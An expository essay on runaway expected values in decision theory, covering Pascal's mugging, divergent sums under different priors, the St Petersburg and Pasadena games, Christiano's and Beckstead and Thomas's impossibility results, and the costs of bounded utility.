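# Runaway expected values and whether the utility function, the probabilities or the rule is at fault

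## How expected utility works and how it can run away

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its recommendations are sensible for decisions about umbrellas and insurance, but very odd when a minute chance of a vast payoff outweighs everything else. Suppose a stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to save a quadrillion (10^15) lives in a distant galaxy. Almost anybody would refuse, but hardly anybody can be certain that the promise is empty. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives amounts to a thousand expected lives saved, more than any charity could save for five dollars. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) described a similar case involving a threat, and Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. Philosophers still disagree about which step of the calculation is wrong,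 and some think none is.

### What the theory multiplies

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the three outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.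 A utility function therefore has to represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to a person, which is different from the amount of money involved. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper might not. The average payout is 10,000 ducats for both, but the ducats are not worth the same to each of them.

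Utility is also not the same as moral value, although the two are easy to confuse when the outcomes are lives saved. Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, including preferences between gambles. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, separates a claim about how good things are from a claim about how to weigh risks. Somebody can hold that two billion happy lives are exactly twice as good as one billion, and still deny that a gamble on lives is as good as getting its average number of lives for certain. For that person, the number that measures goodness differs from the number whose expectation should guide choice. "Expected value" usually means the average of the moral values, which coincides with expected utility only if utility is proportional to value.

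The gap between utility and value matters most at the extremes, where it decides whether utility has a limit. A bounded utility function never goes above some finite ceiling or below some finite floor. An unbounded one has no such limit, although every single outcome still gets a finite number. (Pascal's wager, with its infinitely good heaven, raises a different problem.) The simplest unbounded function gives n saved lives a utility of n. For a bounded one, take

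U(n) = 1,000n / (n + 1,000)

Under this function, each additional life saved adds utility, but total utility never reaches 1,000. This changes the agent's attitude to risk. Saving a thousand lives for certain has utility 500, while an even chance of saving any number of lives, however large, has an expected utility below 500. The agent therefore prefers saving a thousand lives for certain to a coin flip that could save a trillion.

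### Where the probabilities come from

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. Under Bayes's rule, the odds on the hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the odds that the stranger has supernatural powers start at one to a million. The stranger then correctly names a card that somebody has drawn from a shuffled pack. Someone with powers would be certain to succeed, while someone guessing would have one chance in 52. If we ignore the possibility of a conjuring trick, the likelihood ratio is 52, and the odds rise to 52 to a million, or about one to 19,000. Four correct cards in a row, each drawn from a full pack, would multiply the original odds by 52 four times and bring them to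 about seven to one in favour.

This only works if the prior is above zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Someone who starts by giving the stranger's powers zero probability will still do so after any number of correct cards. Avoiding this is the main attraction of open-mindedness, the policy of giving every possible hypothesis a probability above zero (philosophers also call it regularity). De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, uses a version of this policy in a formal model whose agent gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could describe and that fits what the agent has observed so far. But an open-minded agent must also include the stranger's offer, and any larger offer, in its expected utility sum.

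### A bad ranking and a missing total

Two different failures go by the name of runaway expected utility.

One way expected utility can run away is by producing a ranking that looks absurd. A guest essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 people. The second saves ten people on average, so it ranks higher if utility equals lives saved, even though choosing it means that the one person dies and almost certainly nobody is saved. The general view behind such rankings is fanaticism, which holds that any sure good, however great, is worse than some gamble with an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite good. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Their example is a person who gives up a hundred more years of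 life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite span, and so almost certainly dies at once. Russell adds a negative counterpart, the view that accepting any sure loss is better than running a tiny risk of a large enough loss.

Maximizing expected utility with a utility function that has no upper bound leads to fanaticism. For any sure good of utility u and any probability p above zero, however small, there is an outcome with utility greater than u/p, and a chance p of that outcome has a higher expected utility than the sure good. This argument doesn't require infinite utilities. The charity with the remote chance has a finite expected utility of ten, and the only objection is that this shouldn't make it the better choice.

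The other failure is divergence, in which the expected-utility sum does not settle on a finite number. Divergence requires infinitely many possible outcomes, which an open-minded agent always has. When the sum diverges, there may be no ranking of the agent's options. If giving the stranger five dollars has infinite expected utility, then so does a second act that offers half the chance of each benefit, because half of an infinite total is still infinite. Comparing expected utilities therefore can't rank the first act above the second, even though the second is plainly worse.

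### One sum, three priors

A simple family of cases shows when expected utility diverges. Let hypothesis n be that n lives are at stake in the stranger's offer, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, with exactly one of these hypotheses true. Hypothesis n has probability C/n^a, where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1, which requires a to be greater than 1. Saving n lives has utility n^b. Hypothesis n therefore contributes its probability times this utility, or C/n^(a−b), to the expected utility of paying.

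The sum converges only if a − b is greater than 1. We can see this by grouping the hypotheses from n to 2n, from 2n to 4n, and so on. A group that starts at n has about n members, each contributing about 1/n^(a−b), so the group contributes roughly n^(1−(a−b)). If a − b is below 1, each group contributes more than the last, and if it is exactly 1, each contributes about the same amount, so in both cases the total grows without limit. If a − b is above 1, the contributions shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite.

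The table shows the running total of expected utility, in lives, as the calculation includes larger and larger claims. Utility is linear (b = 1), and the total behaves differently for each of the three values of a.

| Prior | Up to 100 lives | Up to a million | Up to a trillion | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 7.1 | 765 | about 766,000 | infinite |
| a = 2 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 17.1 | infinite |
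| a = 3 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

At a = 1.5, the larger claims dominate. Each doubling adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. If the calculation stops at any large number, the claims between a tenth of that number and the number itself supply about two-thirds of the total.

The divergence is harder to spot when a = 2. Hypothesis n contributes only 0.61/n lives to the expected value, so each hypothesis adds less than the one before, and the total grows so slowly that someone who stopped at a trillion lives might think it had nearly settled. But each doubling of the cutoff adds about 0.42 lives, so the total grows without limit. A sceptic therefore needs to say more than that bigger promises are less believable, or even that they are less believable in proportion to their size. Under this prior, a promise of twice as many lives is a quarter as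 probable, and the sum still diverges. At a = 3 it is an eighth as probable, and the sum converges, with nearly all of it coming from the first few hypotheses.

Ordinary evidence against the stranger does not make the expected value finite when a = 2. If a discovery made every hypothesis above a thousand lives a thousand times less probable relative to the others, every term in the tail would shrink by that factor, but a thousandth of an infinite total is still infinite. Only evidence that counts more and more strongly against the hypotheses as n grows could make the total finite.

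Possible harms make the problem worse, because they can leave the expected utility undefined rather than infinite. Suppose the stranger is as likely to kill n people as to save them, still with a = 2. Adding each gain to the matching loss gives a total of zero. Adding two gains for every loss gives about 0.21, although the terms are the same. Other orders can give any number, so the expected utility has no definite value.

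### Three repairs that all work

Take the a = 2 case with benefits only, and change one ingredient at a time.

If utility is capped at 1,000, so that saving more than a thousand lives counts the same as saving a thousand, the expected utility of paying becomes 5.2. Any finite cap gives a finite expected utility under any prior, because the average of utilities that never exceed the cap can't exceed it either. Making utility grow more slowly, without a cap, can also work. If saving n lives has a utility equal to the square root of n, a − b becomes 1.5 and the sum is about 1.6.

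Steepening the prior also makes the expected value finite, without any change to the utility function. Raising a from 2 to 3 gives an expected value of 1.37, as in the table, but raising it only to 2.1 is enough and gives 6.8.

Another option is to keep the utility function and the probabilities but treat every hypothesis with a probability below one in a million as having zero probability. That removes every hypothesis involving more than 779 lives and leaves an expected utility of 4.4.

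All three repairs turn an infinite total into a modest one, but its size depends heavily on a number that somebody has to choose. Raising the cap from a thousand to a million increases the total from 5.2 to 9.4. Lowering a from 2.1 to 2.01 increases the total from 6.8 to 61. Moving the cut-off from one in a million to one in a trillion increases the total from 4.4 to 8.6.

The repairs also differ in how they handle fanaticism. Capping utility at 1,000 prevents both fanaticism and divergence, because a one-in-a-million chance of any prize is then worth at most 0.001. Ignoring small probabilities prevents fanaticism only when the chance of the prize is below the cut-off. A steeper prior can help only where the probabilities are open to dispute. An agent with a = 3 and linear utility gets a finite answer about the stranger, but if a fair lottery fixes the chance of winning at one in a trillion,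 the agent will still give up a sure good for a large enough prize.

Each repair makes the arithmetic work, so the dispute is about which one can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them, and treats each challenge to the theory as a rejection of one or more of these. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proves that the sum fails to converge for a broad class of open-minded priors and unbounded utilities, then asks which assumption to change and suggests that bounding the utility may be simplest. Simplicity is some reason to bound utility, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the trillionth life matters as much as the first.

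There are four diagnoses of runaway expected values. The first is that the utility function should not grow without limit, because no outcome is good enough to outweigh everything else however unlikely it is. The second is that the probabilities are wrong, because a reasonable prior makes extreme hypotheses so improbable that their payoffs cannot compensate. The third accepts the utilities and the probabilities but rejects the rule that multiplies and adds them. Some people who take this view ignore very small chances, while others rank the troublesome gambles without giving them numerical expectations, an approach that *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes. The fourth is that nothing has gone wrong, at least with the fanatical rankings. On this view, which *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* states in its title, the remote chance really is the better choice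 and the intuition against it is mistaken.

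## The St Petersburg game, where a fair coin fixes the probabilities

Much of the doubt about the stranger's offer concerned how likely it was to be genuine. The St Petersburg game removes that doubt because a fair coin fixes the probabilities. A player tosses the coin until it first lands heads, and if this happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n ducats. A head on the first toss pays 2 ducats, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on without limit. How much should someone pay to play?

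The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible ending adds exactly 1 to the expected winnings:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected payout is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Someone who values ducats in proportion to their number should therefore pay any finite price for a ticket, even though half of all games pay 2 ducats, three-quarters pay no more than 4, and only one in 512 pays more than 1,000.

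The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the game to a 1713 letter from Nicolaus Bernoulli to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In Bernoulli's version, a player rolls a die until a six comes up, and the prize doubles with each roll. Montmort replied that such problems "have no difficulty" and did no calculation, but each further roll adds five-thirds as much to the expectation as the roll before. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and the game is named after the St Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738.

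### Bernoulli's logarithm and Cramer's cap

Daniel Bernoulli, whose rich man and pauper appeared earlier, kept the probabilities and changed the utilities. On Bernoulli's account, the utility of wealth is its logarithm, so doubling a fortune always adds the same amount of utility, however large the fortune already is. With logarithms to base 2, a prize of 2^n ducats has utility n to a player with no other wealth. The expected utility of a ticket is then

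½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + … = 2

Four ducats also have a utility of 2, so this player would be just as happy with 4 ducats as with a free ticket. Richer players value the game more, because losing the price of the ticket hurts them less. Someone with 1,000 ducats would pay about 11 for a ticket, and someone with a million would pay about 21.

Cramer had proposed something similar in a letter to Nicolaus in 1728. He wrote that a sensible person would get no more pleasure from an enormous sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. If money stops mattering at 2^24 ducats, about 17 million, the first 24 tosses still add 1 ducat each to the game's value. The chance that all 24 land tails is 1/2^24, and every prize beyond that point counts as 2^24 ducats. The remaining tosses therefore add only 1 ducat in total, which makes the game worth 25 ducats.

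Cramer realized that many people would reject the idea that extra money is worth nothing beyond some point, and offered the square root of the winnings as an alternative measure of their utility. By this measure, a ticket is worth about 5.8 ducats, or 2.9 in Cramer's own version, where every prize was half as large.

The logarithm and the square root keep expected utility finite only because the prizes grow slowly enough. If a first head on toss n instead pays 2^(2^n) ducats, the first four prizes are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 ducats, and the fifth is over four billion. The base-2 logarithm of 2^(2^n) is 2^n, so each toss again adds 1, this time to expected utility, which is therefore infinite for Bernoulli's player. Prizes of 4^n make expected utility infinite under the square root.

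The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit. For every n, such a function gives some outcome a utility of at least 2^n. A game that awards this outcome when the first head comes on toss n has an expected utility of at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …, however slowly utility rises with money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a 1934 work by Karl Menger with the point that larger prizes restore the paradox. Modern versions of the game therefore state the prizes directly in units of utility. The prizes need not be money, and the economist Robert Aumann suggested open-ended experiences such as entering a monastery or doing research that might have spectacular results.

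A true ceiling on utility like Cramer's blocks the trick, because no outcome has enough utility to make it work. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that rational agents must have bounded utility for this reason. But wanting to avoid a paradox is not evidence that utility is bounded.

### A bank with a trillion ducats

An obvious objection is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar, because no bank is indefinitely large. Suppose the bank holds 2^40 ducats, a little over a trillion, and hands over everything it has if the first 40 tosses are all tails. Those 40 tosses contribute 40 ducats to the expected winnings, and the 1/2^40 chance of winning the bank's 2^40 ducats contributes 1 more. The game is then worth 41 ducats, and doubling the bank's wealth would raise that only to 42.

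This is a sensible price for a ticket from a real casino, but it is the price of a different game, with the same coin and different prizes. The limited bank caps what the player can receive, whereas Cramer capped how much the player can enjoy it. A limited bank doesn't solve the problem for a player whose prizes are measured in utility and who has no reason to think they must stop at 2^40.

Other practical objections are easy to get around. The bank doesn't need unlimited reserves, since it will owe only a finite amount and could raise the money after the last toss. No one has to wait through a long run of tails either, because one dart thrown at random at a line can replace all the tosses. It lands in the first half with probability ½, in the next quarter with probability ¼, in the next eighth with probability ⅛, and so on.

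A player might still doubt that the bank will keep its word. This changes the probabilities, but it doesn't remove the paradox unless the player gives the offer no chance of being genuine. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argued in 2012 that the paradox is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's word, "contagious". Even a one in 10^30 chance that the offer is genuine makes the expected winnings infinite.

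The problem also affects people who aren't selling tickets, because any act with some positive probability of leading to the game has infinite expected utility too. An open-minded agent can't rule out that taking an umbrella will lead to a St Petersburg game, or that leaving it at home will. Both acts then have infinite expected utility, and the chance of rain makes no difference to the comparison.

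Harris Nover and Hájek invented a more troublesome variant, the Pasadena game. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility when n is odd and loses that much when n is even. The possible outcomes contribute 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … to the expected utility. This series adds up to about 0.69 in the order of the tosses but, as with the stranger who might either kill or save, to something else in other orders. Nover and Hájek imagine that somebody writes the payoffs on cards, drops them and picks them up in a different order. This doesn't change the game, so there is no reason to treat one total rather than another as its value. An act with even a tiny probability of leading to this game has no defined expected utility.

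Giving all such games probability zero would stop them from affecting the expected values of other choices, but an open-minded agent wouldn't rule them out completely. Hájek and Smithson suggest a compromise, an indeterminate probability that ranges from zero up to some positive number. The agent could then choose as if the game were impossible without quite ruling it out. That may be good enough for everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella, but it gives no guidance to someone who already holds a valid ticket, because a fair coin fixes the probabilities of the tosses.

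### A gamble that is better than itself

An agent might respond by giving up on numerical totals and simply saying which gambles are better than which. But unbounded preferences cause trouble even then, and even when the agent knows every probability exactly. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves this without assuming that the agent has a utility function or can compare every pair of gambles. The proof uses three conditions:

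- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- Unbounded Utilities: there is a baseline outcome Z and an endless series of prizes G1, G2, G3, …, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent prefers an even chance of Z or G2 to getting G1 for certain, an even chance of Z or G3 to getting G2 for certain, and so on. The agent also prefers an even chance of Z or G1 to Z itself.
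- Dominance: suppose B1 is better than A1, B2 is better than A2, and so on without end. Then a gamble that leads to B1, B2, … is better than one that leads to A1, A2, … with the same probabilities.

No agent can satisfy all three. Consider a gamble that gives Z with probability ½, G1 with probability ¼, G2 with probability ⅛, and so on. The table shows two ways to run it.

| Probability | One way to run the gamble | Another way to run it |
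|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Z | even chance of Z or G1 |
| 1/4 | G1 | even chance of Z or G2 |
| 1/8 | G2 | even chance of Z or G3 |
| 1/16 | G3 | even chance of Z or G4 |
| … | … | … |

The final probabilities are the same either way. In the right-hand column, for example, G1 comes up with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, G2 with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and Z with probability ½ in total. But in every row the agent prefers the entry on the right. By Dominance, the agent must prefer the gamble to itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

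If harms can also grow without limit, a weaker principle is enough for a contradiction. Christiano's Weak Dominance says that a gamble is better than some outcome if everything it might lead to is better than that outcome, and worse if everything it might lead to is worse. Suppose a gamble's results are worth +1, −2.2, +4.84, −10.65 and so on, each 2.2 times as large as the last and opposite in sign, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Their contributions to the expected value are +0.50, −0.55, +0.61, −0.67 and so on. If we pair them off from the start, every pair is a net loss, so the gamble is worse than nothing, but if we set the first aside and pair off the rest, every pair is a net gain, so the gamble is better than nothing.

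Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, illustrate the consequences of such preferences with a woman called Lin, who values each dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A version of the game that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if no head has come up, is worth n dollars to Lin. The full game never pays less than the shortened version and might pay more, so it is worth more than n dollars, whatever n is. Yet Lin shouldn't give up an infinitely valuable good for a ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay only a finite amount. Every sure outcome is therefore worth either less or more than the ticket. Adding infinite utilities wouldn't change this, since any sure outcome with an infinite utility would still be better than the ticket.

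Somebody across town now offers to swap Lin's ticket for $100 plus a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game. The round trip costs $50, so the deal looks worth it. On arrival, Lin learns that the other game has already finished and paid $16. Lin's own ticket, with its result still unknown, is worth more than $116, so Lin refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. Lin would also have refused if the other game had paid $16 million. Lin could have known before leaving that the trip would end in a refusal and a $50 loss, and that staying at home was sure to be better.

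Lin has broken what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with positive probability, and one option is at least as good as another in every case and better in at least one, then it is better overall. Whatever the result of the other game, Lin prefers to keep the ticket whose result is unknown. If Lin learned that ticket's result instead, Lin would prefer the other ticket. The principle therefore implies that each ticket is better than the other. Russell and Isaacs also state a version for gambles with known probabilities, Countable Independence, which implies Christiano's Dominance.

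Most decision theorists accept these principles when the list of cases is finite, and Russell and Isaacs argue that their reasons apply just as well to infinite lists. People who violate the finite principle choose plans that are sure to turn out worse than an available alternative, and will sometimes pay to avoid information or reject the advice of a better-informed friend with the same goals. Even an ordinary question, such as exactly what someone will see when looking out of a window, can have infinitely many possible answers.

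Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and saint Petersburg*, draw the opposite lesson from agents whom others can exploit for a sure loss even though their preferences show no obvious defect. They conclude that arguments from exploitation are invalid if nothing else solves the problem. Another way to excuse Lin is to say that each decision was rational when Lin made it, and that a series of rational decisions can end badly. Russell and Isaacs reply that this excuse would also cover violations of the finite principle. That seems right, and it makes rejecting only the infinite principle harder to justify.

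Agents with bounded utility satisfy Countable Independence, which is a better argument for bounding utility than the wish to avoid a paradox. Strictly speaking, the principle doesn't require a numerical ceiling. Russell and Isaacs describe someone who prefers any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to the park. The principle allows this because the aquarium is the top of the scale. It does rule out an endless series of gambles, each at least twice as good as the last. It therefore still conflicts with the view that every life saved counts equally, since saving 2 lives, then 4, then 8, and so on is such a series.

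A ceiling on utility also has strange consequences. The philosopher Vann McGee pointed out that for someone with bounded utility, there must be a future date so distant that a thousand years of perfect happiness starting then would be worth less than a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs agree that this is weird and say "we're not sure what to think". They put less weight on the intuition that the game isn't worth much, because people have a poor feel for large quantities. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than 2,000.

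### Excluding the game, or giving it an infinite value

Both results combine infinitely many gambles into one, which an agent could refuse to allow. One reply to Christiano's essay is that unbounded utilities are harmless as long as very good and very bad outcomes are unlikely enough for every gamble to have a finite expected utility. Combining finitely many such gambles always produces another, so the ordinary finite axioms still hold. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) gives this approach formal support by deriving expected utility theory without the usual limit on utility, for any distribution with a finite mean.

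The drawback is that the agent has no preferences about the St Petersburg game, not even about whether to accept a free ticket. It is odd to say that there is nothing to have a preference about, since a coin and a list of prizes specify the game completely. Christiano adds that real beliefs may also produce infinite expected values. If someone is unsure how many happy people the universe will contain, the expected number may already be infinite by their own beliefs. The exclusion would then apply to ordinary choices as well as hypothetical gambles.

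Another option is to compare gambles outcome by outcome. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. Both games have infinite expected utility, but the average difference between them is 1, so Colyvan's method ranks Petrograd higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the method can fail when some of the prizes are themselves tickets to the St Petersburg game, because it may then require subtracting one infinity from another.

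In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord tries to avoid this kind of subtraction by assigning the game a specific infinite number. He uses the hyperreals, a number system that extends the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. The list of an infinite sum's running totals represents a hyperreal number, which is the sum's value. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which represent an infinite number called ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the running totals 2, 4, 6, … and equals 2ω. Two lists represent the same number if they agree in enough places, and a mathematical device called an ultrafilter determines which sets of places are enough.

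For the St Petersburg game, Ord adds the contributions in order of the size of the prize. Prizes of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 never occur, so they add nothing, while prizes of 2, 4 and 8 add 1 each. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which grow like a base-2 logarithm. The value of the game is log₂ ω, rounded down to a whole number, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. A half chance of a ticket is worth half as much as a ticket, whereas with ordinary infinity the two were equal. Ord concludes that it would be premature to limit utility merely because some sums diverge.

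However, the values depend on the order of addition. If we add the contributions toss by toss, the same game is worth 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, which is infinitely more than Ord's figure. Also, when every prize is doubled, the new value is 2 less than double the old one. Ord suggests that adding the outcomes by probability, from the worst to the best, might fix the second problem.

The conflict with sure-thing reasoning remains. Someone who owns a good worth exactly log₂ ω, rounded down, should be willing to swap it for a ticket, but is then certain to win a finite prize and regret the swap. Russell and Isaacs raised this objection. *Evaluating the Infinite* acknowledges it, and Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle behind it in infinite cases. A more precise infinity lets the agent compare many gambles that once looked equal, but the agent still has to explain why Lin's predictable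 loss is acceptable.

Better ways of summing also don't help when the game is finite. If the St Petersburg game stops after 1,000 tosses, its expected utility is exactly 1,000. An agent who maximizes expected utility would therefore prefer a ticket to a guaranteed 999 units, although about 511 tickets in 512 pay less than that. If the coin is fair, the agent can avoid this choice only by valuing the largest prizes less or by adopting a different rule, such as neglecting small chances, as Nicolaus Bernoulli advised.

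## A chain of good trades that ends in a terrible gamble

Beckstead and Thomas describe a person who reaches a long shot through a series of trades that each look good, rather than facing it all at once as in the St Petersburg game. The person is dying, there is no afterlife, and God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. If a ticket fails, the person dies that night. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

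| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5.3 × 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades, the person almost certainly dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that stopping earlier would have given ten billion years with a probability above 0.99. But it is hard to say which trade the person should have refused. Someone whose utility is proportional to years of life would accept every trade, because each one multiplies the expected years by 9.99. As in the St Petersburg game, no choice of prior removes the problem, because the case stipulates the probabilities.

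### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness, or fanaticism: however small a chance is, a large enough finite payoff makes it better than any given sure thing.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there is some payoff x and some slight drop from p to q such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
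- Non-transitivity: some gamble A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory is not timid, there is some slight drop in probability, say 0.1%, that a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for. Some larger payoff with probability 0.999 is then better than a payoff x for certain, and some still larger payoff with probability 0.999² is better again. Repeating this step eventually brings the probability below any positive number, and it falls below one in a trillion after 27,618 steps. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble in the series is better than x for certain. The argument works for any starting payoff and any final probability, so the theory is reckless.

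The proof does not rely on multiplying utilities by probabilities, so it also covers rivals to expected utility theory, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. In her theory, a cautious agent gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. A chance p of a prize with utility u is worth r(p) × u, where the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a prize is worth a quarter of the prize's utility. Yet each of the devil's trades still multiplies the ticket's value by 9.98 for someone who values every year equally. This kind of caution prevents recklessness only if utility also has a ceiling. Ignoring small probabilities does prevent recklessness, but it makes the agent timid near the cut-off.

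Giving up transitivity would let the person say that every trade was an improvement and that the whole series was a disaster. One reader of Francis's summary of the paper defended this by pointing to non-transitive dice, where each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. The devil's tickets can behave the same way. If each ticket pays out only when the previous one would have, every new ticket is 999 times as likely to give more years than the old one as to give fewer. Yet the first ticket almost always beats the last. But comparing how often each gamble wins ignores the size of the gains and losses, so a gamble that usually comes out ahead can still be worse. And if the person prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge for a swap back to the first and start the series again. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour giving up transitivity, although they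 think their paradox is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously.

Keeping transitivity narrows the dispute. People who see nothing wrong with fanaticism can accept the last ticket. Those who blame the utility function or the rule must refuse one of the trades and explain why no gain at that point could be worth losing a thousandth of the probability.

### Where a bounded agent stops

Suppose the person's utility for t years of happy life is

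U(t) = 1,000t / (t + 500 million)

Over an ordinary lifespan, each year adds almost the same amount of utility. The function reaches half its upper limit of 1,000 at 500 million years and never reaches the limit itself.

| Trades | Years | Probability | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.9900 | 952.4 | 942.9 |
| 11 | 100 billion | 0.9891 | 995.0 | 984.1 |
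| 12 | 1 trillion | 0.9881 | 999.5 | 987.6 |
| 13 | 10 trillion | 0.9871 | 999.95 | 987.0 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^-22 | just under 1,000 | 1.9 × 10^-19 |

This person stops after 12 trades, with a 98.8% chance of a trillion happy years, which is far better than the devil's last ticket. But the next trade, for ten trillion years, would lower the probability to 0.9871, and at that probability no finite lifespan has an expected utility above 987.1. The person would therefore turn down even 10^50,000 years to avoid losing a thousandth of the probability. If each trade lowered the probability by less, the same problem would arise at longer lifespans. With a quadrillion years on the ticket, no extension would make up for losing a millionth of the probability.

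How many trades the person accepts depends on where the utility function levels off. If utility reached half its maximum at 5 × 10^20,000 years, the person would accept 20,004 trades and have about one chance in 490 million of surviving the night. A bounded utility function therefore rules out fanaticism in the strict sense, but gambles that look fanatical can still maximize expected utility.

### The costs of a ceiling and a floor

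Near the ceiling, even enormous differences between outcomes barely matter. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. An alternative gives 10^80 years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the agent turns down the alternative because of the extra second. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a version in which one more person's headache on tails outweighs a vast number of extra happy lives on heads. A dislike of long shots can't explain these choices, because the coin is fair.

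Another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples counts against every form of timidity, whether or not it comes from bounded utility. A raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. An upgrade makes a win save 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of wins a fault occurs and only 999 people are saved. A second upgrade raises the number saved without a fault to 100,000 and lowers the number saved with a fault to 998. Each further upgrade multiplies the first number by ten and reduces the second by one. After 1,000 upgrades, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and nobody is saved if the fault occurs.

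An agent may be timid about this drop from 10% to 9.9% and hold that no number of lives saved could make up for it. If the agent's preferences are transitive, at least one upgrade was not an improvement. Yet every upgrade gives a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people, in return for a 0.1% chance of losing one more life.

A floor on utility has stranger effects, because it encourages gambling when things are already terrible. In the mirror image of the function above, a trillion years of misery has a utility of −999.5. A gamble with a 99.9% chance of 10^50,000 years of misery and a 0.1% chance of escaping misery altogether has an expected utility of about −999, so the agent prefers it to a trillion years of misery for certain. In Kosonen's example, an extra lollipop on tails can outweigh a vast number of extra miserable lives on heads. A floor seems harder to defend than a ceiling,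 since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad after many others.

Someone with bounded utility will also still take some long shots. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, observes that real choices often involve small changes to a probability that is already substantial, as when one vote slightly improves a candidate's chances. Suppose someone with the bounded function above has a 99.99% chance of a trillion happy years and a 0.01% chance of immediate death. They can have an extra year whatever happens, or a slightly higher chance of the trillion years. Someone who values every year equally would give up the extra year for an increase of more than one in a trillion, but the bounded agent would give it up for an increase of only one in five trillion. To the bounded agent, an extra year on top of a trillion is worth almost nothing, so it matters mainly if they would otherwise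 die immediately.

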